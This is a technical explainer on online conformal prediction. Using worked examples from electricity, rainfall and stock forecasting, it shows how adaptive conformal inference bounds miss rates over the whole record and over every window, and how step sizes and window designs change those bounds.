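# Coverage over every window of time in online conformal prediction

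## How online conformal prediction keeps a long-run average on target

Conformal prediction turns the output of any predictive model into a prediction set, which is a set of answers that should contain the true answer with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and co-workers developed it for data whose order carries no information. Online conformal prediction adapts it to a stream of data. In each round, the method outputs a set, the true answer arrives, and the method adjusts the next set. A miss is a round in which the true answer lies outside the set. Gibbs and Candès (2021) showed in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that a one-line adjustment keeps the long-run share of misses at a chosen level on any stream, even one chosen by an adversary.

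### Scores, thresholds and prediction sets

Suppose a model forecasts that a town will need 100 megawatt-hours of electricity tomorrow. A score measures how badly a candidate answer fits the forecast. The simplest score is the distance between the two, so 94 has a score of 6 and 107 has a score of 7. The prediction set contains every answer whose score is at most some threshold. A threshold of 6 gives the interval from 94 to 106, and a higher threshold can only add answers. A threshold below zero gives the empty set, since no score is negative. A threshold above the largest possible score gives the full set, which contains every answer.

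Ordinary conformal prediction picks the threshold from past scores. Suppose the target miss rate, alpha, is 0.1, and the forecaster has 19 past days that were not used to fit the model. The forecaster computes the score of the true answer on each of those days, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. If that score is 6, the threshold is 6.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this assumption. If there are also no ties, tomorrow's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks among the 19 old scores and itself. Tomorrow's interval covers the true demand exactly when that rank is 18 or lower, which happens with probability 18/20, or 90%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal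 Prediction*, prove the general result that coverage is at least 1 − alpha for any model, score and sample size. A bad model produces wide sets, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

### What drift does to the guarantee

The ranking argument fails when tomorrow's score tends to be larger than the old ones. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) demonstrates this with two and a half years of data about electricity transfers between two states. Ordinary conformal prediction, with a 90% target, undercovered for a long stretch in the middle of the record and then recovered. When the experimenters shuffled the same data, coverage stayed close to 90% throughout. Shuffling changes only the order, so the drift must account for the failure. Gibbs and Candès found something similar in forecasts of stock market volatility, where intervals with no online adjustment failed for the mortgage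 company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They displayed only four of the twelve stocks they examined, chosen because the failure there was plain, so the example shows that drift can cause such failures but is weaker evidence of how often it does.

*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) gives a theorem for independent data points whose distributions change from one to the next. If most of the past distributions are close to the new point's distribution, coverage is nearly what it would be without drift. But small differences can add up over a long horizon. *OmniST* (2026), a paper on forecasting at unmonitored sensor locations, describes how a threshold fixed on an earlier period systematically undercovers later points as seasons and regimes change.

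Large shifts of unknown form require a different guarantee, one that holds for arbitrary data, meaning data about which nothing is assumed. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) point out in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* that guaranteeing coverage in every round on such data would require infinitely wide intervals, because the next answer could be anything. Like the rest of this literature, they instead guarantee that the share of misses will be close to alpha after many rounds. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) rightly describes this as a weaker guarantee. It is an arithmetical fact about a finished record and involves no probability, whereas the guarantee for exchangeable data gives, in advance, a probability that the next set will contain the answer.

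### The update and the sum behind it

Adaptive conformal inference, the method of Gibbs and Candès, corrects its sets after every answer. In the threshold form that much of the later work uses, the rule is

next threshold = threshold + step size × (miss − alpha),

where miss is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it did not. The user picks the step size, a positive number. With alpha at 0.1 and a step size of 1, a miss raises the threshold by 0.9 and a covered round lowers it by 0.1. In the electricity example, a threshold of 6 and a true demand of 108 produce a miss, so the next threshold is 6.9. Nine covered days in a row then bring it back to 6. One miss in ten rounds leaves the threshold where it began.

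The long-run theorem follows almost directly from that balance. Suppose every score and the first threshold lie between 0 and some number B. If the threshold rises above B, the next set is the full set, so a miss is impossible and the threshold must come down. It can therefore exceed B by at most one upward move, which makes its highest possible value B + step size × (1 − alpha). If the threshold drops below 0, the next set is empty, so a miss is certain and the threshold must go up. Its lowest possible value is therefore −step size × alpha. The threshold always stays within a range of width B + step size.

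Now add up the updates over T rounds. The intermediate thresholds cancel, which leaves

final threshold − first threshold = step size × excess misses,

where the excess misses are the number of misses minus alpha × T. The left-hand side is at most B + step size in either direction, so

size of the excess misses ≤ (B + step size) / step size.

The right-hand side does not depend on T, so the gap between the average miss rate and alpha is at most a constant divided by T. If forecast errors in the electricity example never exceed 20, the number of misses stays within 21 of its target. It lies between 79 and 121 after 1,000 days, and between 9,979 and 10,021 after 100,000 days.

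The theorem holds on every sequence whose scores stay within the range, even if the forecaster retrains the model or changes the score function every day. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani add that the user can run the update without knowing B, but needs B to calculate the bound.

Raising the step size from 1 to 2 lowers the bound from 21 to 11, but each miss then widens the interval twice as much. Susmann, Chambaz and Josse (2023), in *AdaptiveConformal*, ran a simulation with an 80% coverage target and found that as they raised the step size, average coverage stayed near 80% but the interval widths varied more from round to round. Steps may also shrink over time. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, proved that if the steps never increase, the gap between average coverage and the target is at most (B + first step) / (latest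 step × T), so a smaller latest step makes the bound looser.

The original 2021 version adjusts the nominal level, which is the miss rate requested from ordinary conformal prediction, instead of the threshold. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) note this difference in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* before they analyse the threshold form. After a miss, the method lowers the nominal level, then reads the threshold off the recent scores as before. A level below 0 produces the full set and a level above 1 the empty set, so by the same argument the level stays within a range slightly wider than 0 to 1. The raw scores no longer need to be bounded, but the method occasionally produces infinite intervals.

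In their experiments, Gibbs and Candès started the level at 0.1 and used a step of 0.005. With these values, their theorem limits the gap between the actual and target number of misses to 181 in either direction. Because the level has little room to fall from 0.1, a run that starts there can have at most 21 misses too many, but it can have up to 181 too few.

### Pinball loss and regret

The update has a second reading, as a way of minimising a loss. The pinball loss charges a threshold for its distance from the score of the true answer, at a different rate on each side:

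- if the score exceeds the threshold (a miss), the loss is (1 − alpha) × (score − threshold);
- otherwise the loss is alpha × (threshold − score).

With alpha at 0.1, a threshold that is 2 too low has a loss of 1.8, and one that is 2 too high has a loss of 0.2. Over a long list of scores, the single threshold with the smallest total loss is the 90% quantile, the value that about a tenth of the scores exceed.

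Coverage depends on the slope of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the threshold rises. The slope is alpha − 1 in a round with a miss and alpha in a covered round, so in both cases it equals alpha − miss. (When the score exactly equals the threshold, the slope is ambiguous, and the convention is to use the value for a covered round.) Gradient descent, the standard way to reduce a loss step by step, subtracts the step size times the slope from the threshold. This is the update of adaptive conformal inference.

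The gap between the miss rate and alpha is therefore the size of the average slope, as Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*. In *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025) named the general property, saying that a method is in gradient equilibrium if the average slope along its path tends to zero. For the pinball loss this means long-run coverage, and for squared error it means predictions that are neither too high nor too low on average.

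Most online learning theory is instead about regret, which is the method's total loss minus the total loss of the best single threshold chosen in hindsight. For adaptive conformal inference in threshold form, Bhatnagar and colleagues give a regret bound of order B²/step size + step size × T. If the user knows T in advance and sets the step size in proportion to B/√T, the bound becomes of order B√T, and regret per round tends to zero. A good regret bound therefore depends on a well-chosen step size, even though the coverage theorem holds at any fixed step size.

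Regret is useful because a method can meet its coverage target with worthless sets. For example, it could output the full set in nine rounds out of ten and the empty set in the tenth, which would give a miss rate of 10% on any data. In the electricity example, suppose that every score equals 6. A constant threshold of 6 then has zero loss, while this method, with thresholds of 20 and just below 0, averages a loss of about 1.8 per round, so its regret keeps growing.

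Low regret does not guarantee coverage either. Susmann and colleagues describe a case in which the forecast is always 0 and the truth is always 1. A threshold held at 0.999 misses every time, but with alpha at 0.1 its loss is only 0.0009 per round higher than that of the perfect threshold of 1. Without further assumptions, low regret and coverage need separate proofs, even when low regret is required on every window, meaning every run of consecutive rounds of a given length.

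### Losses other than a miss

The summing argument also works for losses that take values other than 0 and 1. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) replaces the miss in the update with any bounded loss that falls as the sets widen, and alpha with a target for that loss. Its theorem requires the loss to be below the target for the full set and above it for the empty set. Under these conditions the threshold moves back from either extreme, as it did before because of certain coverage and certain misses, and the gap between the average loss and the target again shrinks like 1/T.

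One example estimates the distance to every point in a road scene from a camera image. The loss is the share of pixels whose true depth falls outside the predicted interval, with a target of 20%. Over 2,000 test images, coverage averaged 80.00% and the intervals averaged 18.04 metres long. Coverage came this close to the target largely because of the update, while the interval length depends heavily on the model.

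In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) adjust a decision, such as how much distance a robot keeps from pedestrians, without using prediction sets. The full set is certain to cover the outcome, but there may be no decision that is certain to be safe at once. They assume instead that some sufficiently cautious setting brings the average loss down to the target or below within a fixed number of rounds, K. The bound is one-sided, because an average loss below the target is acceptable, and it loosens as K grows.

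### From the whole record to a stretch of it

All of these theorems concern an average that starts at the first round, but a user usually cares about some particular period. In the stock market experiments, Gibbs and Candès also tracked coverage over moving periods of 500 trading days. With the adaptive method, coverage varied no more than one would expect from independent misses at a 10% rate. That result is encouraging, but it comes from twelve stocks, and the theorem does not imply it.

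The results are less clear for the forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in California that Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani studied. The official ensemble forecast had a coverage target of 80%, which implies 2 misses in 10 weeks, but it missed 8 times in a 10-week stretch during the winter wave of 2020–21. Their own method, which extends the update with a forecast of upcoming scores, missed 3 times in the same stretch. Ten weeks are too few to distinguish 3 misses from the 2 implied by the target, and a long-run theorem guarantees little over so short a period.

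Bastani and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which Gibbs and Candès (2022) call natural in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*. Adaptive conformal inference might reach its target average without ever finding the right level, by swinging between sets that are too narrow and sets that are too wide so that the errors cancel. The long-run theorem permits this offsetting, or banking, so someone who relies on the sets during a particular week or month has to ask what can be inferred about that period from an average over all rounds.

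## How to work out the longest run of failures an average permits

A method can cover more often than its target requires and then fail for a long stretch, or it can fail first and make up for it later. We can work out how long the failure can last by keeping a running total of excess misses. With alpha at 0.1, a miss adds 0.9 to the total and a covered round subtracts 0.1.

Suppose a method covers 900 rounds and then misses 100 in a row. The account falls to −90 and climbs back to 0. In the reverse order, it climbs to 90 and falls back to 0. Both records end with a miss rate of exactly 10%. If the failures come first, the running miss rate starts at 100% and reaches 10% only at the end, but if they come last, it never exceeds 10%. An auditor who watches only the running average will therefore notice the early run of failures at once but will never notice the late one. A running budget, which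 caps the misses at alpha times the rounds after every round, also permits the late run. It can require larger sets too, because, as *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes, misses can exceed the cap by chance even when the sets have a miss probability of exactly alpha.

### Full sets followed by empty sets

The simplest policy that banks coverage, which Bhatnagar and colleagues describe in an appendix, doesn't use the data. It outputs the full set for the first 1 − alpha fraction of the rounds and the empty set for the rest, which requires the number of rounds, T, to be known in advance. Its miss rate differs from alpha only through rounding, by at most 1/T, but its regret grows in proportion to T.

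If we know only that a method's miss rate over T rounds equals alpha, its longest possible run of failures is alpha × T rounds. This limit grows with the length of the record: at alpha = 0.1, it is 100 rounds in a record of 1,000 and 100,000 rounds in a record of a million.

Spreading the empty sets out, as in the earlier example with one empty set in every ten rounds, removes the long run of failures but leaves the sets as uninformative as before. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses such a policy as a baseline, called the "Trivial Predictor". For a 90% target, this baseline never misses twice in a row, so a limit on runs of failures does not guarantee informative sets.

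Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, explain the limits of the average using the conditional miss rate, which is the probability, given everything seen so far, that the next set misses. If a policy outputs only full and empty sets, this rate is always 0 or 1, but its average over all rounds can still equal the 10% target exactly. In a single round, the gap between the rate and the target is then 0.1 for a full set and 0.9 for an empty one, which averages 0.18 over the record. Liang, Ren and Chen point out that the usual guarantee controls how far the average rate is from the target, but not the average of these single-round gaps.

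### How easy data lead a sensible method to the same result

Adaptive conformal inference responds to the data, but a long easy period can still lead to a long run of misses. With alpha at 0.1, a step size of 0.01 and scores between 0 and 1, each covered round lowers the threshold by 0.001 and each miss raises it by 0.009. The following cycle is calculated from the update rule, not observed in an experiment.

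1. The threshold starts at 1.008. For 1,008 rounds the true answer has a score of 0. The sets cover it every time, and the threshold falls to 0.
2. The scores then jump to 1 and stay there. The first hard round is a miss and raises the threshold to 0.009. After 111 misses the threshold is 0.999, which is still too low, so the 112th hard round is also a miss. It raises the threshold to 1.008.
3. The scores return to 0, and the cycle starts again.

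One cycle contains 112 misses in 1,120 rounds, exactly 10%, so it can repeat forever without violating the long-run theorem. If the record instead begins with a threshold of 0 and the hard rounds, the misses come before the covered rounds that offset them.

A long run of failures doesn't require an adversary. It could happen to prediction sets for hourly rainfall at a place with a long dry season. During the dry season, the forecast and the rainfall are both zero every hour, so the score is always 0. After 42 days, or 1,008 hours, the set contains little more than the forecast itself. When the storms arrive and the forecasts are badly wrong, the threshold rises by only 0.009 per miss, so the sets can fail for 112 hours in a row, or more than four and a half days.

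The run of misses is shorter if the scores don't jump to their maximum. If every stormy hour has a score of 0.5, the threshold only has to climb to 0.5, which takes 56 misses. A short dry spell also leads to fewer misses than a long one. If the threshold is at 0.5 when a 90-hour dry spell begins, it falls to 0.41, and ten misses bring it back.

### A limit for every window

Unlike the full-then-empty policy, adaptive conformal inference has a longest possible run that does not depend on the length of the record. The proof is the sum from the long-run theorem, started at a different round. For any window, it gives

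threshold after the window − threshold at its start = step size × excess misses in the window.

The threshold stays within its range of width B + step size at every round, where B is the highest possible score, so the bound for the whole record also holds for every window:

size of the excess misses in any window ≤ (B + step size) / step size.

With B at 1 and a step size of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.01/0.01 = 101. A run of L misses has 0.9 × L excess misses, so L can be at most 101/0.9, which rounds down to 112. The cycle above therefore contains the longest run that these settings allow. A stretch without any miss can last at most 101/0.1 = 1,010 rounds.

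A window of m rounds can contain at most 0.1 × m + 101 misses. The table shows what this limit implies for windows of different lengths. Its figures, like the cycle, were calculated from the update rule.

| Window length | Most misses allowed | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | 112 | 100% |
| 200 | 121 | 60.5% |
| 500 | 151 | 30.2% |
| 1,000 | 201 | 20.1% |
| 2,020 | 303 | 15% |
| 10,100 | 1,111 | 11% |

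In windows of up to 112 rounds, the bound allows every prediction to miss. It guarantees a miss rate of at most 15%, which is 5 percentage points above the target, only over windows of at least about 2,020 rounds, because 101/2,020 is 0.05. With one prediction per day, that is about five and a half years.

A better proof could improve these figures only slightly. Suppose the threshold starts at 0 and a cycle of one hard round and nine easy rounds, which returns it to 0, repeats 190 times. After that, there are 111 hard rounds, eight easy rounds and a final hard round. This sequence produces 302 misses in 2,020 rounds, one fewer than the bound allows.

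The method already stores its threshold, so an auditor can use the equation to compute the exact number of excess misses in a window by subtracting the threshold at its start from the threshold at its end and dividing by the step size. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) makes this observation about the whole record, for a version of the method that adjusts the nominal level. A run of misses that began now could last at most (B − current threshold) / (step size × (1 − alpha)) misses, rounded up. This gives 45 misses at a threshold of 0.6 and the full 112 at a threshold near 0, after a long easy period.

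In the original method of Gibbs and Candès, which adjusts the nominal level, the limit of 21 excess misses for their settings applies only to a record counted from the first round. A later window can begin with savings, so it can have as many as (1 + 0.005)/0.005 = 201 excess misses. To reach that limit, the forecast errors would first have to shrink every day for 1,800 trading days, about seven years, while the level climbs from 0.1 to 1. If the errors then grew every day, the sets could miss 223 times in a row.

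The same bound permits 251 misses in a 500-day window, a miss rate of about 50%. Gibbs and Candès found steady coverage over windows of this length in their stock data, with miss rates far below that limit.

### Choosing a step size, and when the limit fails

A larger step size shortens the permitted run. With alpha at 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1, the formulas give:

| Step size | Rise of the threshold after a miss | Most excess misses in any window | Longest run of misses | Window needed for a tolerance of 5 points |
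|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0045 | 201 | 223 | 4,020 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 101 | 112 | 2,020 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 21 | 23 | 420 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 11 | 12 | 220 |

At a step size of 0.1, the cycle shrinks to 108 easy rounds and 12 hard ones, and the miss rate is still exactly 10%. The drawback is that every miss, even one due to chance, now raises the threshold by 9% of the range of possible scores (second column).

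All of these figures depend on the assumptions that keep the threshold within a fixed range. One is that the method outputs the full set when the threshold exceeds B, or when the nominal level falls below 0. Many users would rather have a wide but finite interval, which can miss. For example, Wang and Hyndman (2026), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, replace infinite bounds in one of their comparison methods with bounds based on the largest score seen so far. The panel data paper explains that with its own finite fallback sets, each miss lowers the level further, even when the level is already negative, so nothing keeps it within a fixed range. The limit on the length of a run then disappears too, unless another assumption replaces it.

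The calculation also assumes that the scores have a maximum possible value. With a step size of 0.01, scores that start above the threshold and grow by 0.01 per round will stay above it forever, since the threshold rises by only 0.009 per round. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the general condition in their work on gradient equilibrium. For gradient descent with constant steps, the average slope tends to zero if and only if the iterates grow more slowly than the number of rounds. In this example the threshold grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so even long-run coverage fails.

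Late feedback also lengthens the permitted run. The outcome of a seven-day-ahead forecast can affect the threshold only a week later, and the method keeps issuing sets in the meantime. In the bound that Wang and Hyndman prove for constant steps, each extra round of delay adds one to the permitted number of excess misses, which is negligible compared with 101 but not with 11.

### Steps that shrink over time

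When the data are independent draws from one distribution and the score function is fixed, a constant step size infinitely often produces sets that are certain to miss and, also infinitely often, sets that are certain to cover. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved this in their work on decaying step sizes, assuming that alpha is a rational number. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the threshold instead settles at the correct value. But as the steps shrink, the threshold needs more and more misses to recover from a bad position.

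Their experiments used a step of 1/t^0.6 in round t, which is about 0.016 in round 1,000, 0.004 in round 10,000 and 0.001 in round 100,000. Suppose easy data have brought the threshold down to 0, and every score then equals 1. The misses continue until 0.9 times the sum of the steps in the run reaches 1. By this calculation, a run that begins in round 1,000 can last about 72 rounds, one that begins in round 10,000 about 282, and one that begins in round 100,000 about 1,115. With a constant step of 0.01, a run can last 112 rounds whenever it begins.

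A longer run of failures also needs a longer stretch of easy data before it. For the threshold to fall from 1 to 0 by round 10,000, the data would have to be easy for roughly the previous 2,300 rounds. A stable period that long is quite possible, and one would choose shrinking steps for that situation.

Slower decay would help, but the convergence theorem limits how slow it can be. Gui and colleagues consider steps proportional to 1/t^(1 − β), for which the gap between the miss rate and alpha after T rounds is at most a constant divided by T^β. The number of excess misses can then grow like T^(1 − β). For these steps, the convergence theorem requires β to be below 1/2, so when the theorem applies, the bound on excess misses grows faster than the square root of T.

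An experiment on Australian electricity demand in the paper on decaying steps compared steps of 1/t^0.6 with a constant step of 0.05, using half of 45,312 hourly measurements as the time series. Long-run coverage quickly approached 90% with both. Over rolling windows of 1,000 rounds, coverage stayed closer to 90% with the constant step. It fluctuated more with the decaying steps, but no more than with the best single threshold chosen in hindsight.

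The any-window bound explains much of this difference. With scores between 0 and 1, a constant step of 0.05 permits at most 21 excess misses, so coverage in a window of 1,000 rounds is always within 2.1 percentage points of the target. The longest possible run is 23 misses, whereas shrinking steps would permit a run of about 459 by the end of the same series.

Angelopoulos and colleagues nevertheless argue that the constant step does not perform better. After several chance misses in a row, it has to output an overly wide set to bring the average back, which they call overcorrecting. This is a small-scale form of banking in which the misses come first and the extra coverage follows soon after. Their objection is sound if the quality of each individual set matters most. But the 2.1-point limit is still useful to someone who needs a guarantee over 1,000 rounds on data that may shift, and the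 shrinking steps provide no comparable limit.

The paper also allows the step to grow again when the data appear to have shifted. If a detector resets the step from 0.004 to 0.05 in round 10,000, a run that begins after the reset can last only 23 rounds instead of 282. Until the detector reacts, misses continue at the old pace. Each reset also loosens the long-run bound, so coverage still converges only if resets are rare enough relative to the length of the record and the steps do not shrink too quickly.

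### A window bound from bounds at two times

Some methods have no threshold whose range is easy to calculate, but do have a bound on the excess misses from the first round up to any given time. This also gives a bound for any window, because the excess misses in a window are those up to its end minus those up to its start. Their absolute value is therefore at most the sum of the bounds at those two times. Wang and Hyndman derive this rule in an appendix and divide by the window length to bound the gap in the miss rate.

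The rule is general because it ignores how the method works, but that can also make it loose. For the constant step of 0.01, the long-run bound is 101 at every time, so the rule gives 202 for a window, twice the direct result. The sum allows for an account that goes from −101 at the start of the window to +101 at the end. That cannot happen in adaptive conformal inference, because both values correspond to thresholds in the same range, which is only 101 steps wide.

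With steps of 1/t^0.6, the long-run bound is 2 × T^0.6, which is 472 after 9,000 rounds and 502 after 10,000. The rule therefore permits 472 + 502 = 974 excess misses in the 1,000 rounds between, which rules out no sequence of misses. Summing the updates within the window, as in the proof for the whole record, gives a better bound of (B + first step) / (last step in the window). This equals 502 and limits the miss rate in the window to about 60%. The guarantee is still weak, but the improvement shows why it is better to use the threshold's range directly when it is available.

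The sum of two bounds is informative only if the window is long compared with that sum. If the bounds grow like T^0.6, windows must grow faster than T^0.6 for their coverage to approach the target, and a window of fixed length eventually has no coverage guarantee. Wang and Hyndman draw the same conclusion about fixed-length rolling windows. Their intervals use separate thresholds for the upper and lower ends, each with half the permitted misses, which doubles the bound on how far coverage can fall short.

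Actual coverage can be far better than such a bound implies. In one of their simulations, they ran their method on 100 artificial series of 5,000 observations each, and coverage over rolling windows of 500 differed from the 90% target by less than 0.3 percentage points on average. Independent misses at a 10% rate would give an average deviation of about 1.1 points, so the method must have been offsetting its misses within the windows. But these series came from a stable process, and the forecasting model had the right form, so they did not test the long easy periods and sudden changes that produce the worst windows. In *conformalForecast*, Wang and Girolimetto (2026) found that overall coverage on prices in five Australian electricity regions was generally close to the target, but rolling coverage varied between methods and forecast horizons.

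The rule needs a numerical bound at each end of the window. If a theorem states only that the miss rate converges to alpha, it gives no bounds to add, and the runs of misses may grow without limit. For instance, a method could miss 10 times in a row after 1,000 rounds, 100 times after 100,000 and 1,000 times after 10 million. If it missed 10% of the time between these runs, its long-run miss rate would still converge to 10%.

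## How to choose the windows a guarantee should cover

The limits on runs of misses so far came from an update rule and its step size, but someone who commissions a prediction method usually decides first which stretches of time matter and how many misses each may contain. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use a target miss rate of 0.01 and windows of 1,000 rounds (about six weeks of hourly forecasts), so a window may contain 10 misses.

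### Blocks or rolling windows

Suppose the specification allows 10 misses in each block of 1,000 rounds. A method can cover the first 990 rounds of a block, miss the last 10, miss the first 10 rounds of the next block, and cover the rest. Both blocks comply, even though the method missed 20 times in a row. If the limit instead applies to every window of 1,000 consecutive rounds, the 11th miss in a row is a violation, because all 11 lie within one window.

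A rolling limit also implies the block limit, wherever the blocks begin, so it suits people who may start relying on the sets at any time. Under a block limit, someone whose six weeks straddle two blocks can see 20 misses, twice as many as the target rate allows.

Blocks are easier to administer than rolling windows. They can match a billing period or a regulator's reporting period, and the method needs only one counter, which it resets at each boundary. Blocks are also easier to audit, because neighbouring rolling windows share 999 of their 1,000 rounds, so a single run of 11 misses puts 990 windows in violation.

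The two limits also differ after a run of 10 misses. The rolling limit allows no more misses in the next 990 rounds, whereas the block limit allows 10 more once the next block begins. A user who prefers blocks but finds 20 misses in a row too many can halve the blocks to 500 rounds and allow 5 misses in each. The longest possible run is then 10 misses, although 1,000 consecutive rounds can still contain 15.

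### The shortest useful window

A window of m rounds may contain at most alpha × m misses, rounded down. At a 1% target miss rate, this limit is zero for every window shorter than 100 rounds. If the guarantee covers all windows of such a length, the method cannot miss in any round, since every round belongs to one of them. On arbitrary data, this requires outputting the full set every time. The shortest windows that allow informative sets have 1/alpha rounds, which is 10 at a 10% target and 1,000 at 0.1%.

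A window of exactly 1/alpha rounds is still very strict. When alpha is 1%, the window is 100 rounds, and a rolling limit allows one miss and then requires 99 covered rounds. If each informative set misses with probability 1%, a miss occurs after 100 rounds on average. The next 99 sets must then be full, so about half of all sets will be full even on stable data. Rounding can make the limit stricter. A window of 199 rounds also allows only one miss, a rate of about 0.5%, so it is best to use multiples of 1/alpha.

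*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) shows that the same threshold applies to conditional miss rates. If, with probability at least 1 − delta and on any data, a method keeps the average conditional miss rate since the first round at or below alpha at all times, then in each round before 1/alpha it can output a bounded interval with probability at most delta. This is because the data could shift in that round and make a miss almost certain, which would add nearly 1 to the sum of the conditional miss rates. At that point, the sum may not exceed alpha times the number of rounds, which is less than 1.

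Anyone who needs a guarantee over a shorter period has to accept a higher miss rate. For example, a limit of 2 misses in any 24 hours is workable, but it permits a miss rate of 8.3%.

### One length or all lengths

A limit on misses in windows of one length also limits misses in longer windows, because they can be divided into windows of that length. If any 1,000 consecutive rounds contain at most 10 misses, any 5,000 contain at most 50. The limit does little to constrain shorter windows, since all 10 misses may fall in ten consecutive rounds.

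A useful specification can't require a 1% miss rate at every window length, because that would forbid all misses in windows shorter than 100 rounds. One solution is to add a constant to the number of misses allowed. Adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.01 and scores between 0 and 1 satisfies such a limit, with at most alpha × m + 101 misses in any m rounds. But at a 1% target, this allows 111 misses in 1,000 rounds, so it can't replace a limit of 10. Another solution is to combine two limits, such as at most 5 misses in any 100 rounds and at most 10 in any 1,000. The 100-round limit restricts runs of misses, and the 1,000-round limit keeps the rate on target.

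Published guarantees for "all windows" are not always guarantees of coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) credits Bhatnagar and colleagues with simultaneous coverage over windows of arbitrary size, but their result for all lengths bounds regret, which does not guarantee coverage.

### Hard or fading windows

A hard window counts a miss in full for 1,000 rounds and then drops it. A fading window instead multiplies the weight of every past round by a discount factor, slightly below 1, each time a new round arrives. The method needs to store only one number, the discounted excess misses:

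new value = discount factor × old value + miss − alpha.

Dividing this number by the total weight of all rounds gives the gap between the weighted miss rate and alpha. There are several ways to translate a discount factor into a window length:

| Discount factor | Total weight | Total of squared weights | Rounds until a weight falls below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 688 |
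| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500.3 | 6,905 |

*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (Yang, Yang and Zhang, 2026) uses the total weight, which approaches 1/(1 − discount factor) in a long record. This is the natural choice for comparison with a hard window, but when the factor is 0.999, the total approaches 1,000 and the most recent 1,000 rounds carry only 63% of the weight. The total of the squared weights matters for the error bound below.

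Suppose the specification allows a discounted total of 10 misses, with a factor of 0.999. Starting from a clean record, a method can miss 10 times in a row, as it could under a hard rolling window that allows 10 misses in 1,000 rounds. It can then miss again after about 100 rounds instead of 990, because the old misses count for a little less by then. As a result, 1,000 consecutive rounds can contain 19 misses.

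Zhang, Bombara and Yang (2024), in *Discounted Adaptive Online Learning*, prove a coverage guarantee for fading windows. Their method computes the next threshold from the discounted excess misses through a steeply rising function, so the sets grow quickly when misses accumulate. If every score is at most D, then at all times

size of the discounted excess misses ≤ 2 × c × √V + 15 × c² × G, where c = 1 + √log(1 + 2D/ε).

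Here ε is the user's rough guess at the scale of the threshold, with a default of 1. V is the sum of the squared slopes of the pinball loss, each multiplied by its squared weight, and G is the largest slope after discounting. A slope has size 1 − alpha after a miss and alpha after a covered round. The method does not require D as an input.

With alpha at 0.1, a discount factor of 0.999, and D and ε both 1, V is at most 405 and G at most 0.9. The bound is then 139, so the weighted miss rate can exceed its target by at most 13.9 percentage points. If misses occur at a steady rate of one round in ten, V is only about 45 and the bound falls to 8.4 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the worst-case bound rises to 83 points, which is of little use.

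The proof gives a much tighter limit on overcoverage. Whenever the discounted excess misses are zero or negative, the method sets the threshold to zero. The round then counts as a miss, because Zhang and colleagues treat a score equal to the threshold as a miss. The discounted total therefore cannot fall below −1.8 in this example, so a long easy period cannot keep accumulating extra coverage that would offset later misses.

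However, a fixed discount factor does not force the long-run miss rate to alpha. In each round, 0.1% of the discounted excess fades and new misses can replace it, so the bound would permit the excess to stay at about 94 forever, with a miss rate of about 19.4%.

Guarantees for hard windows also apply to fading ones. Yang and colleagues show that discounted regret against a fixed threshold is a weighted average of the regrets over the last 1, 2, 3 and more rounds, and the same algebra works for excess misses. When scores lie between 0 and 1, adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.05 has at most 21 excess misses in any window, so its discounted excess is also at most 21, whatever the discount factor. The bound for Zhang and colleagues' method is much looser, at 139. But if the scores can unexpectedly reach 100, the bound for adaptive conformal inference grows to 2,001, while theirs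 grows only to 280, which makes their method more attractive when the scale of the scores is unknown.

It also has a bound on discounted regret, which is regret with the same fading weights. Adaptive conformal inference uses gradient descent with a constant step, for which the recommended step size in theory is (D/G) × √(1 − discount factor²), where G is now the largest possible slope. This is about 0.05 in the example with a factor of 0.999. Because the step size depends on the discount factor, a user who picks a step size also implicitly picks a fading window.

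Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a stream of images with varying corruption and a 90% coverage target. Over the worst 100 consecutive images, coverage was 8 points off target with a discount factor of 0.999 and 9 points off without discounting. A simplified discounted version, which has no guarantee, did best at 7 points off, and the method of Bhatnagar and colleagues was 10 points off. These differences are too small to settle the choice. Overall coverage was 88.4% with discounting and 89.4% without, which fits a bound that allows coverage to be further below the target than above it.

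Setting the discount factor to zero at chosen times and to one otherwise erases the past at those times, which turns the fading window back into blocks.

### Misses only, or overcoverage too

A method that always outputs the full set satisfies any upper limit on misses. Requiring a minimum number of misses as well can prevent this, but the method may then have to miss on purpose. Gui and colleagues study a rule that limits the excess misses counted from the first round. It outputs the full set when another miss would break the upper limit, and the empty set when another covered round would break the lower one. When one limit is looser than the other, they find that the looser one determines how fast the penalty on stable data grows with the length of the record.

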